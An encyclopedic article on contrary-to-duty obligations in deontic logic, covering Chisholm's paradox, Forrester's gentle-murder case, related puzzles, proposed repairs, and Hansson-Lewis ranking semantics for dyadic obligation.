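# Contrary-to-duty obligations and dyadic deontic logic

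## What a contrary-to-duty obligation is

A contrary-to-duty obligation is an obligation that applies once someone has broken another obligation. If you promise to help a friend and don't turn up, you ought to apologise. A driver ought not to run into people, but a driver who does must stop at the scene. Such rules are common in morality and law, but they have caused a great deal of trouble in deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed out the trouble in a 1963 article that introduced these obligations into the field.

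### Primary obligations and what follows a breach

In each case, a primary obligation applies from the start: to keep the promise, return the book on time, or hit nobody. When someone breaks it, a further obligation applies. This is the contrary-to-duty obligation, a conditional obligation whose condition holds only if someone breaks a primary obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the condition as itself forbidden.

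Chisholm's first example was a two-part instruction to keep your appointments but, if you see that you cannot, to give notice. Ostalé García (2014), in *Sellars y los imperativos contrarios al deber*, notes that the label "contrary-to-duty" can apply to the whole instruction or only to its second half, and that the second usage has become standard. Under this usage, a conditional obligation is contrary to duty only relative to a set of norms. "If Juan flies, he must carry a passport" is an ordinary travel rule. If a court order forbids Juan to fly, the same rule becomes a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when he is breaking the order.

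Whether the driver's duty to stop is contrary to duty depends on which norm it is measured against. California's *Vehicle Code section 20001* requires the driver of any vehicle involved in an accident that injures another person or causes a death to stop immediately, whether or not the driver was at fault. The British provision, *Duty of driver to stop, report accident and give information or documents*, applies where an accident happens "owing to the presence of" the vehicle on a road, which covers a careful driver hit by somebody else. The duty to stop is not strictly contrary to duty relative to a rule against careless driving, because its condition can hold when the driver has broken no rule, but it is contrary to duty relative to the broader norm that there ought to be no injuries on the road.

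A driver can also break the duty to stop. In California, a driver who leaves the scene faces imprisonment, a fine of $1,000 to $10,000, or both. For the British offence, the Sentencing Council's *Fail to stop/report road accident* (2017) gives a maximum of six months in custody and an unlimited fine. The obligation to pay such a fine is contrary to duty relative to the obligation to stop.

Many contrary-to-duty obligations are meant to stop, limit, disclose or remedy the violation that triggers them. These are repair norms; Governatori and Rotolo (2006) use the term "reparational obligation". Ostalé García's example is the rule that whoever steals must give back what he stole. A rule that sends the thief to prison punishes the theft without undoing any of it, so it is not a repair norm.

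### Why a system of norms needs them

People sometimes neglect their duties, and what they do next still matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the rationale for contrary-to-duty obligations, and it explains why they come up wherever people discuss guilt, confession, compensation, punishment or damage control. Suppose a code's only rule forbids theft. If one thief returns the goods the next morning and another keeps them, both have broken the rule, and the code gives no ground for preferring the first thief's conduct.

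Replacing the two rules with a single primary obligation, either to return the book on time or to pay, changes the norm. A borrower who pays would then have complied fully, and the fine would become the price of a longer loan. Under the original rules, she has met one obligation but broken another, and the library can still complain that the next reader had to wait. A formal account of these norms has to represent both the violation and what should happen next.

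A machine that acts on its own needs such norms for the same reason. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, regard reasoning about violations as key to systems of many interacting agents, because an autonomous agent may either follow a norm or break it and has to take the norm into account in both cases. If a designer specifies only correct behaviour, the machine has no guidance once it fails. An automated car that has just struck a cyclist can no longer satisfy the rule against striking cyclists, but it still has to do something in the next second. Even a machine that never breaks a rule has to respond to violations by others. Another driver may run a red light, or another program may delete files it had no authority to touch, and the right response then differs from the right response when nobody has done anything wrong.

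### The operator O and possible worlds

We need some notation to test whether a logic can express these norms. Let A and B stand for sentences. Then ¬A means "not A", A ∧ B means "A and B", and A ∨ B means "A or B, or both". A → B is the material conditional, the simplest "if ... then" in logic. It is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is equivalent to ¬A ∨ B. For example, "if the book is late, the borrower pays" is true whenever the book is not late, whether or not the borrower pays. An ordinary "if" usually implies a closer connection between the two sentences, and much of the difficulty with contrary-to-duty obligations comes from this difference.

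The operator O turns a sentence A into the sentence OA, which reads "it ought to be the case that A" or "it is obligatory that A". A is forbidden when O¬A is true, and permitted when O¬A is false. The operator does not specify who must act or by when.

Standard deontic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) treats as the benchmark of the field, interprets O using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be. In one world the book is back on Tuesday and nobody pays anything, in another it is a week late and the borrower pays, and in a third it is a week late and she refuses to pay. For each world, the logic picks out a set of ideal worlds, in which everything obligatory at the original world happens. It assumes that there is always at least one. OA is true when A holds in all of the ideal worlds. A doesn't have to hold in the actual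 world, so the logic allows for broken obligations, such as when the book ought to be back but is still on the borrower's shelf.

Three principles of the system do most of the work in what follows. Obligation distributes over implication:

O(A → B) → (OA → OB)

In words, if it ought to be that if A then B, and A ought to be, then B ought to be. Suppose it ought to be that if a clinic gives a vaccine, it records the dose, and the clinic ought to give the vaccine. Then it ought to record the dose. This follows because in every ideal world the clinic gives the vaccine and, if it gives the vaccine, records the dose, so it records the dose in every ideal world.

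Obligations do not conflict:

¬(OA ∧ O¬A)

In standard deontic logic, A and not-A cannot both be obligatory. The clinic, for example, cannot be obliged both to record the dose and not to record it. The logic assumes that at least one ideal world exists, and if the clinic had both obligations, that world would have to both contain the record and lack it. The principle is contentious because someone can promise Jones to meet him and promise Smith not to meet Jones, and many people would say that this person has two conflicting obligations. Standard deontic logic cannot describe this case without contradiction.

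What follows from an obligatory thing is obligatory:

If A → B is a logical truth, then so is OA → OB.

If you ought to return the book undamaged, you ought to return the book, because returning it undamaged logically implies returning it. This principle follows from distribution and a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory. When A → B is a logical truth, the rule yields O(A → B), and distribution then yields OA → OB. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross published a notorious result of this principle in 1941. "I mail the letter" logically implies "I mail the letter or I burn it", so an obligation to mail the letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it, which it seems one could satisfy by burning it.

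Logicians also call the system KD, after its distribution and no-conflict axioms. Broersen and colleagues remark that the field no longer considers it a standard, despite the word "standard" in its name, but people still explain the alternatives by comparing them with it.

### Two classes of worlds and nothing between them

In the late book example, let r be "the book comes back on time" and f "the borrower pays a fine". The primary obligation is Or. The contrary-to-duty obligation, "if the book is late, the borrower ought to pay", can be written in two obvious ways, depending on whether O covers the whole conditional or only its second half.

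The first candidate is O(¬r → f). In every ideal world the book is back on time, so ¬r is false there and the material conditional ¬r → f is automatically true. The formula therefore follows from Or alone, whether or not the library imposes fines. So do O(¬r → ¬f) and an obligation that if the book is late the borrower throws it in the river. This argument goes back to the logician Arthur Prior in 1954, and Ostalé García illustrates it with theft. From "Juan ought not to steal" one can derive both that he ought to return the goods if he steals and that he ought not to return them if he steals. Since ¬r → f is equivalent to r ∨ f, this candidate is also just the merged rule "return it on time or pay", and it follows from Or by the same step that produced Ross's burnt letter.

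The second candidate is ¬r → Of. Given that the book is late, this yields Of, which is true only if the borrower pays a late fine in every ideal world. But in the ideal worlds she was never late, so she pays no fine. Apologies raise the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* observes that there are presumably no apologies in a morally perfect world, because nobody there has misbehaved. "Smith ought to apologise" is then false however badly Smith has behaved. Apologising for a broken promise also implies that one broke it, so by the third principle an obligation to apologise implies an obligation to have broken the promise, which conflicts with the obligation to keep it. Chisholm's set of four sentences, about a man who ought to help his neighbours and does not, combines the two candidate forms and leads to a contradiction.

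Both candidates fail because of how the semantics divides up the worlds. The late-book rule requires a distinction that standard deontic logic does not draw:

| World | Class in standard deontic logic | Place that the late-book rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Book on time, no fine | ideal | best |
| Book late, fine paid | not ideal | worse than the first, better than the third |
| Book late, no fine paid | not ideal | worst of the three |

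The second and third worlds are both outside the ideal set, and O depends only on the worlds inside that set. Yet the whole content of a contrary-to-duty obligation is a preference among worlds outside it, in what van der Torre and Tan call "sub-ideal circumstances". The semantics sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable but does not rank them further, so it has no "worst" or "second best" worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* makes this point to correct the logician Brian Chellas, who wrote in his 1980 textbook that if any obligation goes unfulfilled, ours is one of the worst of all possible worlds.

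*Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* traces the paradoxes of the standard system to its definition of the obligatory as whatever holds in every world of one chosen subset of the possible worlds. *On Chisholm's paradox* concludes that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can "get to" from here, and that we may no longer be able to reach a perfect one.

Ranking the worlds is not enough by itself, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a semantics that uses a full ordering of worlds from better to worse and counts A as obligatory when it holds in all the best ones. The resulting logic is still standard deontic logic, with the same limitation, because an operator that takes only one sentence depends only on the best worlds overall. The condition "if the book is late" has to restrict the evaluation to the best of the worlds in which the book is late, which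 is how Bengt Hansson interpreted conditional obligation in 1969.

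## Chisholm's paradox and its variants

Hansson's operator came six years after the example that did most to make it look necessary. Chisholm published the example in December 1963, in a four-page article in the journal *Analysis* called "Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic". Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, consider it perhaps the most significant paradox in the field, because philosophers have taken it to show that deontic reasoning needs a two-place operator O(B/A). It consists of four sentences about a man and his neighbours:

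1. It ought to be that the man helps his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he helps them, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not help them, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not help them.

The first sentence states the primary obligation and the third a contrary-to-duty obligation. Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, call the second an "according-to-duty" obligation, because its condition holds only if the man does his primary duty. The third is sensible, since neighbours who wrongly expect him may not look for help elsewhere. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives an office example with the same pattern, in which a manager ought to review a budget, ought to submit it for approval if she reviews it, and ought not to submit it if she doesn't.

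Most readers agree that the four sentences are consistent, meaning that they can all be true together, and independent, meaning that none follows from the others. A translation into logic should preserve both properties, but no translation into standard deontic logic does.

### The contradiction

Let h be "the man helps his neighbours" and t "he tells them he is coming". Chisholm's wording suggests that O covers the whole conditional in sentence 2 but only the second half of the conditional in sentence 3. The contradiction then takes four steps:

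| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oh | sentence 1 |
| 2 | O(h → t) | sentence 2 |
| 3 | ¬h → O¬t | sentence 3 |
| 4 | ¬h | sentence 4 |
| 5 | Oh → Ot | line 2, by distribution |
| 6 | Ot | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬t | lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | Ot ∧ O¬t | lines 6 and 7 |

Line 8 contradicts the principle that obligations do not conflict. Given lines 1 and 2, the man helps, and therefore tells, in every ideal world, but given lines 3 and 4, he tells in none of them. The obligation in line 6 follows from another obligation (deontic detachment), while the one in line 7 follows from a fact (factual detachment).

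### Four ways to place the operator

The obvious response is to move the obligation operator O in the conditionals, sentences 2 and 3. In each, O can go before the whole conditional or before its consequent, which gives four combinations. Sentences 1 and 4 remain Oh and ¬h in all four.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Consistent? | Independent? | What follows about telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | no | yes | both Ot and O¬t |
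| h → Ot | ¬h → O¬t | yes | no: 2 follows from 4 | O¬t |
| O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | yes | no: 3 follows from 1 | Ot |
| h → Ot | O(¬h → ¬t) | yes | no: 2 follows from 4, and 3 from 1 | neither |

The formula h → Ot follows from ¬h because a material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. So if the man stays at home, h → Ot is true, and so are h → O¬t and the claim that if he helps, he ought to set fire to the barn.

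The formula O(¬h → ¬t) follows from Oh, just as the late-book formula O(¬r → f) followed from Or, because h logically implies ¬h → ¬t. Whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory (the principle of closure under consequence, or closure for short). O(¬h → t) also follows from Oh in this way, so neither formula can guide the man who stays at home.

The last column shows a further problem. If O applies to each whole conditional, the man who stays at home still ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming, and the obligation not to tell them cannot be derived. If O applies only to the consequents, the obligation not to tell them follows, but it combines with Oh to give O(h ∧ ¬t), so he ought to help them without telling them. This is related to the "pragmatic oddity", the conclusion that one ought both to keep a duty and to make up for breaking it.

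Gabbay and Straßer review these options in *Reactive Standard Deontic Logic* and add that both conditionals should be translated the same way, whatever the man goes on to do. This condition rules out the first and last combinations in the table, which treat the two conditionals differently. It also rules out choosing a translation to suit the facts. With h → Ot and ¬h → O¬t, the second sentence is redundant if he stays at home, and the third is redundant if he goes.

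The material conditional is partly responsible for the paradox. *On Chisholm's paradox* argues that a stronger conditional would let a one-place O express all four sentences. "If he helps, he ought to tell" would no longer follow from his staying at home if it required a real connection between its two parts. But if the stronger conditional still allows modus ponens, sentences 3 and 4 entail O¬t, which combines with the obligation to help to yield an obligation to help without telling.

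Saint Croix and Thomason (2014), in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, show that a similar problem arises even without a conditional. Jones ought to help his neighbours. He will not, so he ought to tell them he is not going to. Standard deontic logic combines the two obligations, so it implies that Jones ought to both help his neighbours and tell them he is not going to help.

One explanation of the paradox is that the available options change, as in the following card game. In each of two rounds, Jones chooses between a queen and a two. He wins $500 for choosing the queen twice, $350 for choosing the two twice, $250 for the two and then the queen, and nothing for the queen and then the two. At the start he ought to choose the queen. If he chooses the two instead, he can no longer win the $500, and he ought to choose the two again. Each "ought" is right for the choices open at the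 time, but nobody should combine them into one plan. This suggests that a better analysis of "if" would solve only part of the problem.

### Gentle murder

The philosopher James Forrester derived a contradiction from a single conditional in 1984. In his example, Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Smith does murder Jones. Let k be "Smith murders Jones" and g be "Smith murders Jones gently".

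| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O¬k | murder is forbidden |
| 2 | k → Og | if he murders, he ought to do so gently |
| 3 | k | he murders |
| 4 | g → k | logical truth: a gentle murder is a murder |
| 5 | Og | lines 2 and 3 |
| 6 | Ok | lines 4 and 5, by closure |
| 7 | Ok ∧ O¬k | lines 1 and 6 |

The formalization implies that Smith both ought and ought not to murder Jones. Moving O in line 2 to cover the whole conditional removes the contradiction, but the resulting formula, O(k → g), follows from O¬k alone. So does O(k → ¬g), which means that it ought to be the case that if Smith murders Jones, he does not do so gently.

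The table uses van der Torre and Tan's version of line 2. In *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, Joaquin (2023) reconstructs Forrester's own argument as starting from O(k → g) and deriving k → Og by the extra principle that if it ought to be that p implies q, and p is true, then q ought to be. Standard deontic logic rightly omits this principle. Since O¬k yields O(k → m) for any sentence m, adding it would make everything obligatory once a single murder occurred. The shorter version of the paradox is more serious because it doesn't depend on this principle.

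Gentle murder adds a case in which the breach and the response to it happen at once, since Smith satisfies the second norm by the act that violates the first. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Chisholm's puzzle, by contrast, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and if you fail you ought to apologise on Saturday. A logic could distinguish those obligations by their dates. Chisholm's own example is harder to date this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* points out that the man would probably phone his neighbours before setting out, so he may tell them he is coming before he helps them.

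Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, note that the example also defeats a solution that treats the condition of an obligation as a state of affairs and its content as an act, because murdering and murdering gently are both acts.

### Fences, dogs and boilers

Prakken and Sergot's own examples contain no acts. In one, the rules for a holiday cottage require that there be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. There is a fence. If k now means "there is a fence" and g means "there is a white fence", every step of the gentle-murder derivation still holds.

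Their second example reproduces Chisholm's full set: there ought to be no dogs; it ought to be that if there are no dogs, there are no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs; and there are dogs. Chisholm's derivation applies unchanged when h means "there are no dogs" and t means "there are no warning signs". The example involves no actions, and the dogs and the signs are present at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that refinements about time or action only postpone the problem, though they are useful elsewhere in deontic logic.

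As Gabbay and Straßer observe, an owner can take down a fence, but nobody can undo a murder. The fence's owner can therefore still comply with the primary rule, so removing the fence and painting it white are competing options for what to do next.

Gabbay and Straßer find the same structure in British rules for gas boilers. Nobody may install an old model, but a household that already has one must add safety measures to it. They imagine a family that gets an old model installed unofficially and then asks a certified engineer to modify it as though it had always been there. The engineer's work satisfies the second rule, but the family has still broken the first.

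### The secret told to one of two people

Belzer (1986), in *A Logic of Deliberation*, describes a case in which two primary obligations interact. Nixon tells you a secret after you promise to follow four rules:

- (a) You should not tell Reagan.
- (b) You should not tell Gorbachev.
- (c) If you tell Gorbachev, you should tell Reagan.
- (d) If you tell Reagan, you should tell Gorbachev.

You then tell Gorbachev. Clearly you should now tell Reagan too, although rule (a) forbids it. Van der Torre and Tan call a variant of this case the Reykjavik Scenario.

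The contradiction here follows almost immediately. Let r be "you tell Reagan" and g be "you tell Gorbachev". Rule (c), written as g → Or, and the fact g give Or, while rule (a) is O¬r. The argument needs neither closure nor distribution, because the contrary-to-duty obligation attached to one primary rule requires what the other primary rule forbids.

Belzer rejects weakening the first two rules to "don't tell Reagan if you don't tell Gorbachev" and "don't tell Gorbachev if you don't tell Reagan", because this loses the fact that telling neither man is better than telling both. Someone who tells both breaks none of the weakened rules, just like someone who tells neither. The original rules imply that telling neither is best, telling both is second best, and telling only one is worst. Counting broken rules doesn't produce this ranking, because telling both breaks two rules, (a) and (b), and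 telling only Gorbachev also breaks two, (b) and (c).

### Quick repairs and their costs

One repair is to drop the principle that obligations do not conflict, so that Ot ∧ O¬t is no longer a contradiction. Some philosophers want to allow moral dilemmas anyway. But Chisholm's man is not in a dilemma. He has stayed at home, so he should not announce that he is coming, and he has no competing obligation to do so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a formal objection. If Ot and O¬t both hold, the rest of the logic yields O(t ∧ ¬t). Since anything follows from a contradiction, closure then makes everything obligatory, and therefore also forbidden.

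A logician might respond by letting obligations combine only when they are jointly possible. Van der Torre and Tan, developing an observation by Bas van Fraassen, show that this is not enough. Take any unrelated sentence m, such as "the man paints his house":

1. Ot yields O(t ∨ m), by closure.
2. O(t ∨ m) and O¬t are jointly possible, so they combine into O((t ∨ m) ∧ ¬t).
3. If t or m is true and t is false, m is true, so closure yields Om.

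If the man had conflicting obligations about a phone call, the logic would imply that he ought to paint his house. Tolerating conflicts therefore requires further changes to the logic, and Chisholm's example gives no reason to think there was a conflict.

Another repair is to drop closure, the principle Forrester himself suspected. This blocks the step from "murder gently" to "murder" and also resolves Ross's paradox of the burnt letter. Van der Torre and Tan report that Lou Goble built such a logic in 1991, in which O¬k is consistent with Og but not with Ok. Prakken and Sergot object that someone obliged not to kill must be able to infer that he ought not to kill by strangling, and he can't do so without some form of closure. They would keep at least a restricted version.

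The repair is also too narrow. A logician can remove closure by giving up only the rule that makes logical truths obligatory. Chisholm's contradiction depends on distribution but not on that rule, so it remains. Belzer's contradiction depends on neither, so it remains even if the logician gives up both.

Another group of repairs changes what O applies to. In a 1985 proposal that van der Torre and Tan summarise, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reads the gentle-murder conditional as meaning that there is an event that is a murder by Smith, and that event ought to be gentle. It does not follow that there ought to be a murder. The same reading works for "there is a fence, and it ought to be white", but not for the dog example, because a warning sign is a separate object rather than a feature of the dog.

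Joaquin argues instead that obligations concern imperatives, such as "stop", not descriptions of what someone does. On this view, Forrester's premises are badly formed and the paradox disappears. But Joaquin also accepts that "go and clean your room" entails "clean your room". By the same pattern, "murder him gently" seems to entail "murder him", so the problem largely remains, and Joaquin still has to explain why the obligation does not carry over.

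The last quick repair is to deny that the original sentences are consistent and independent. If they contradict each other, the logic is right to derive a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the intuitions seem reliable and that there is no independent reason to give them up. Even if some talk about broken duties is confused, this repair would have to show that all of it is. It would imply that every library that requires punctual returns and fines late borrowers contradicts itself as soon as somebody is late.

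### Nine requirements for a solution

Logicians have tried much larger changes than these. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which represents obligations as overridable constraints, lists proposals from the past fifty years, including context-sensitive oughts, obligations that change over time, dyadic operators, sanctions and orderings of models. To compare such proposals, we need a standard beyond avoiding one contradiction.

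The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones supplied one in 2002. *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (2018) works with a list of eight criteria, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nine:

1. **Consistency:** the translated sentences do not contradict each other.
2. **Independence:** none of them follows from the rest.
3. **Generality:** the method also works where no times or acts appear, as with the dogs and the signs.
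4. **Uniformity:** the two conditional obligations have analogous logical forms.
5. **Actual obligations:** the logic can derive what ought to happen given the breach, such as that the man ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming.
6. **Ideal obligations:** it can also derive what ought to have happened, such as that he helps them and tells them.
7. **Violation:** it can represent the fact that someone has broken an obligation.
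8. **No pragmatic oddity:** it does not imply that one ought both to keep a promise and to apologise for breaking it.
9. **Separate translation:** the form of each sentence does not depend on which other sentences are in the set.

Carmo and Jones drew up this standard to support their own logic. The fifth and sixth requirements fit that logic especially well because it has separate operators for actual and ideal obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether "ought" has these two meanings, and instead treats the man's obligations as being of one kind but in force at different times. A rival theory can also meet both requirements this way if it identifies which obligation should guide him now.

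## Ranking possible worlds from best to worst

Suppose a thief robs you. That ought not to happen, so it also ought not to happen that a thief robs you and a passer-by then helps you. But given the robbery, somebody ought to help. The robbery rules out the best worlds, and you get help in the best of those that remain. This example opens David Lewis's 1974 comparison of logics of conditional obligation, reprinted in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (Lewis 2000).

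A logic can express this if it ranks possible worlds from best to worst. Call a world in which A is true an A-world. The Hansson–Lewis truth condition is then:

O(B/A) is true when all the best A-worlds are B-worlds.

The condition A limits the comparison to A-worlds, even if other worlds are better. An unconditional obligation OB is the special case in which the condition is a logical truth (⊤), such as "it is raining or it is not raining". Every world is a ⊤-world, so OB depends on the best worlds overall, as in standard deontic logic. In the late-book example, the book is back on time in the best world, so Or is true. In the best world where the book is late, the borrower pays, so O(f/¬r) is also true.

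### From Danielsson to Lewis

Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, traces this approach to two Swedish works, Sven Danielsson's *Preference and Obligation* (1968) and Bengt Hansson's article "An Analysis of Some Deontic Logics" (1969). Danielsson's truth condition makes O(B/A) true when there is a world with both A and B such that no world with A but without B is at least as good. This condition, which does not mention best worlds, was also used by Bas van Fraassen (1972) and Lewis (1973). It agrees with Hansson's in all the small examples below, but differs when worlds keep getting better without end, so that none is best.

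Hansson applied the ranking directly to broken duties. Prakken and Sergot quote his description of dyadic obligations as "secondary, reparational obligations". He defined three systems, DSDL1 to DSDL3, whose initials stand for "dyadic standard deontic logic". As Parent, in *A complete axiom set for Hansson's deontic logic DSDL2*, explains, they differ in what they require of the ranking:

- **DSDL1** requires only that each world be at least as good as itself.
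- **DSDL2** adds that whenever there are A-worlds, at least one of them is best.
- **DSDL3** adds that any two worlds are comparable, and that if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

Hansson gave no axioms for these systems. Spohn (1975), in *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic*, supplied them for DSDL3.

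Van Fraassen ranked the values that worlds realise, rather than the worlds themselves. A world in which a doctor treats a stranger but misses her daughter's wedding might realise one high value and lack another. Lewis doubted this approach, asking whether values too diverse to combine into one assessment of a world are also too diverse to rank.

Lewis's 1974 paper compares four structures that could support the truth condition:

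- A choice function picks out the best worlds from any set of worlds.
- A ranking compares worlds two at a time.
- A nesting is a series of sets, one inside another, each of which is a stricter or more lenient way to separate ideal worlds from the rest.
- An indirect ranking orders values or positions, and one world may have several, much as Grover Cleveland was both the 22nd and the 24th American president.

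Lewis proved that every choice function has an equivalent ranking and every ranking has an equivalent nesting, but the converses do not always hold. Nestings and indirect rankings are equally general. The extra generality does not affect which formulas are valid, so the choice between these structures is largely a matter of convenience.

### The Chisholm set in four worlds

Chisholm's example needs only four worlds, because the man either helps or doesn't, and either tells his neighbours he is coming or doesn't. *Handout Lecture 2*, by van der Torre, Parent and Sun, ranks them from best to worst as "help and tell", "help only", "neither" and "tell only". These worlds can be scored 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the scores only record the order, so 100, 7, 6 and 0 would produce the same obligations.

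| Sentence | Formula | Worlds to compare | Best of them | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. He ought to help | Oh | all four | help and tell | yes: he helps there |
| 2. If he helps, he ought to tell | O(t/h) | help and tell, help only | help and tell | yes: he tells there |
| 3. If he does not help, he ought not to tell | O(¬t/¬h) | neither, tell only | neither | yes: he does not tell there |
| 4. He does not help | ¬h | none | none | yes, if "neither" or "tell only" is actual |

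All four sentences are true in the two worlds where he stays at home, so the set is consistent. The sentences are also independent, since each can be false while the others are true. Sentence 1 is false if "neither" moves to the top of the ranking, sentence 2 if the two worlds in which he helps are swapped, sentence 3 if the two in which he stays at home are swapped, and sentence 4 if he helps. Both conditionals have the same form, and the model doesn't depend on dates or actions, so it works equally well for the dogs and the warning signs.

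The sentences settle only part of this order. By sentence 1, he helps in all the best worlds, and by sentence 2, "help and tell" is better than "help only". "Help and tell" is therefore the only best world. Sentence 3 puts "neither" above "tell only". But nothing fixes the place of "help only" below the top. In a complete ranking, where any two worlds are comparable and ties are possible, it can go in any of five places:

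1. above "neither"
2. level with "neither"
3. between "neither" and "tell only"
4. level with "tell only"
5. below "tell only"

The scores above use the first of these. That choice reflects the view that an unannounced helper is better than no helper, which is an additional judgement about the case. That judgement would follow from a further norm, such as "if he does not tell them, he ought to help anyway", written O(h/¬t).

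### Two inferences that have to fail

Suppose the man stays at home and tells nobody, so that "neither" is the actual world. Then ¬h and O(¬t/¬h) are both true. But O¬t is false, because he tells his neighbours in the best world overall. This is a counterexample to factual detachment, the inference from O(B/A) and A to OB. Ot is true, so he still has an unconditional obligation to tell them he is coming.

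Strengthening of the antecedent fails in the same model. If O(t/⊤) is true, strengthening would let us add any condition, including that he stays at home, and infer O(t/¬h). But he doesn't tell his neighbours in the best world where he stays at home. More simply, strengthening would take us from Oh to O(h/¬h), which requires him to help in the best of the worlds where he does not help.

As Parent points out, the solution works only because factual detachment and strengthening both fail. Factual detachment would derive O¬t from sentences 3 and 4, but sentences 1 and 2 already make Ot true, so Chisholm's contradiction would return. Strengthening would derive O(t/¬h) from Ot, which contradicts sentence 3.

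Without factual detachment, the man at home can't infer what he ought to do from his conditional obligation not to tell. The semantics does support a more restricted inference. If O(B/A) holds and A is settled, meaning that A is true and can no longer be changed, then OB follows.

Without strengthening, an obligation might not apply to any particular case, since every case has features that the norm does not mention. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) gives the example of a child told not to eat with her fingers, who rightly assumes that this includes asparagus unless somebody says otherwise. A complete ranking supports some of this reasoning, because an obligation still holds when we add any condition that is itself permitted. If some of the best worlds are rainy, the obligation to help still holds given that it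 is raining. But this rule doesn't cover forbidden conditions, which are the ones that matter after a violation.

### Gentle murder and a second failure

The gentle murder example needs three worlds, one with no murder (score 2), one with a gentle murder (score 1) and one with a brutal murder (score 0). O¬k is true because the best world has no murder, and O(g/k) is true because the best world with a murder is the one where the murder is gentle. Both remain true if Smith does murder Jones.

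This solution keeps closure, so whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. Since a gentle murder is a murder, O(g/k) implies O(k/k). But O(k/k) is a conditional obligation and does not conflict with O¬k. Forrester's derivation needed the unconditional Ok, which doesn't follow.

A repair can also go wrong. Van der Torre and colleagues extend Chisholm's example with the norm that if Jones does not help but tells his neighbours he is coming, he should apologise afterwards. They then ask what he should do if he doesn't apologise either, and leave the answer open. Suppose the answer is that he should pay for the help his neighbours had to hire. The bottom of the ranking then divides into three:

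| What Jones does | Score |
|---|---|
| Helps and tells | 5 |
| Helps only | 4 |
| Neither helps nor tells | 3 |
| Tells, does not help, apologises | 2 |
| Tells, does not help or apologise, but pays | 1 |
| Tells, does not help, apologise or pay | 0 |

If he tells and doesn't help, the best remaining world is the one in which he apologises. If he doesn't apologise either, the best remaining world is the one in which he pays. A logic with one operator for primary obligations and another for secondary ones would need a third operator for the apology and a fourth for the payment. With the dyadic operator, we can represent further failures by dividing the lowest-ranked worlds again.

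The apology also can't fully make up for the false announcement, because sentence 3 requires "neither" to rank above every world in which he tells without helping, even if he apologises. The merged rule "return the book on time or pay" lost this kind of difference between avoiding a wrong and making amends for it.

### If you kill, ought you to kill?

The formula O(k/k) seems to mean that if you kill someone, you ought to kill them. The semantics makes O(A/A) true for every A that is true in some world, because the best A-worlds are all A-worlds. Critics have often treated this principle, called identity, as a reason to reject the approach.

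Identity seems to turn facts into obligations. Let k stand for "Smith murders Jones". If Smith does murder Jones, then k is true, and O(k/k) seems to yield Ok. This would violate Hume's law, that no "ought" follows from an "is". Parent replies in *Why be Afraid of Identity?* that this step requires factual detachment, which the semantics does not support. OA follows only if A is settled, in which case nobody can change whether A holds.

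Prakken and Sergot accept that the objection would succeed if O(A/A) expressed an ordinary conditional obligation. But on their reading, it means only that A holds in all the best A-worlds. They consider this no stranger than standard deontic logic's principle that every logical truth is obligatory. They add that nobody could violate O(A/A), since this would require A to be both true and false.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones raise two objections to this defence. First, if it is settled that there is a dog at the cottage, we can infer that there ought to be a warning sign, but identity also implies that there ought to be a dog, so the rule against dogs no longer holds. Second, they argue that somebody must be able to violate a genuine obligation, which rules out obligations to do what is already settled.

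Parent replies that losing the rule against dogs is harmless when the dog is unavoidable. On the second objection, he argues that "it ought to be that A" suggests that A might not happen, but does not logically imply it. This suggestion explains why it sounds odd to call something unalterable obligatory. Similarly, "some of the guests left" suggests that some stayed, but it is still true if they all left.

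The reply keeps the semantics from turning ordinary facts into duties, but it handles the dog example less well. An owner who can no longer remove the dog has still broken a rule, and the landlord may want to fine him for it. Once the dog's presence is settled, the logic cannot express that rule as an obligation in force. It would need dates to express that there was an obligation before the dog arrived.

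Spohn and Carlos Alchourrón proposed to rule out identity, O(A/A), by requiring the condition of an obligation to come before its content in time. The formula would then be ill-formed. But this requirement also excludes "if there is a fence, it must be white", because the fence and its colour exist at the same time. Rewriting that norm as an unconditional obligation to have either no fence or a white one doesn't help, because that obligation already follows from the rule against fences.

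Parent's defence also depends on defining OA as O(A/⊤), and he considers two alternatives. Georg Henrik von Wright defined OA to mean that A is obligatory given a complete description of the actual world. Only one world fits this description, so A is obligatory exactly when it is true in the actual world.

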